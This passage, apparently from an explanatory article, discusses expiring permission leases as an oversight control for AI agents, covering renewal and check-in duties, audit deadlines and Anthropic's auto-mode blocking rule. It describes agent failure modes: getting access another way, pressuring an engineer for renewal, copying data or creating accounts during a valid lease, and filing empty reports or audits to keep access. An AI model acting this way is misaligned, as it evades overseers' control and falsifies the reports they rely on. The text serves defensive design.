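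None of these changes sets a number of hours, and an owner can't assume the revision kept the shutdown timer. The relevant version is the one OpenAI used to train the model in question, because OpenAI instructed models in the 2025 text to ignore earlier and later versions.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with good judgement might well stop after a day without an answer. But the owner needs an outside timer under either approach, because judgement can't help an agent that has crashed or lost track of its obligation to check in.

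Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and hands over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If there is no user interface, the software ends the process instead. This rule depends on the number of blocked actions, not elapsed time, so an agent that did only permitted work for a month would never trigger it.

An owner should word the renewal duty so that the agent must ask in good time and accept the answer, with a refusal counting as a completed request. An instruction to keep the permission alive by any means would work against the 2025 Spec, which prohibited models from pursuing self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating credentials as goals of their own. Training could make this worse if it penalised the agent for every step without a valid permission, because the agent might learn to pester the engineer or get access another way.

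### Which duties expiry protects

A lease enforces the renewal duty directly, because an agent that neglects to renew loses its access. If renewal depends on the engineer's answer to the check-in, the lease enforces the check-in too. The owner can extend this to the other duties by having the permission service block renewal while a report or audit is overdue.

If the agent renews its permission just before an audit becomes overdue, it can work for almost four more hours, so it can go up to ten hours without an audit before it loses access. The service can remove the extra time by never setting an expiry time later than the next audit deadline. Either way, the agent can no longer keep working for months without an audit, and this fixed limit is a safety property that the service can enforce.

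The service can enforce only what it can check, and it can't check whether a report is true. The engineer may answer every question without learning about the one decision that mattered. An agent can also do serious harm in the first minute of a valid lease, and expiry won't recall data the agent has already copied or close an account it has created for itself.

The log audit is the hardest duty to protect by tying it to renewal. The audit is meant to reveal what the agent did wrong, but requiring it for renewal encourages empty findings, just as blocking repairs until a report arrives encourages empty reports. The owner can still require the agent's audit for renewal and also assign the same logs to a second agent or a person whose access does not depend on when they finish or what they find.
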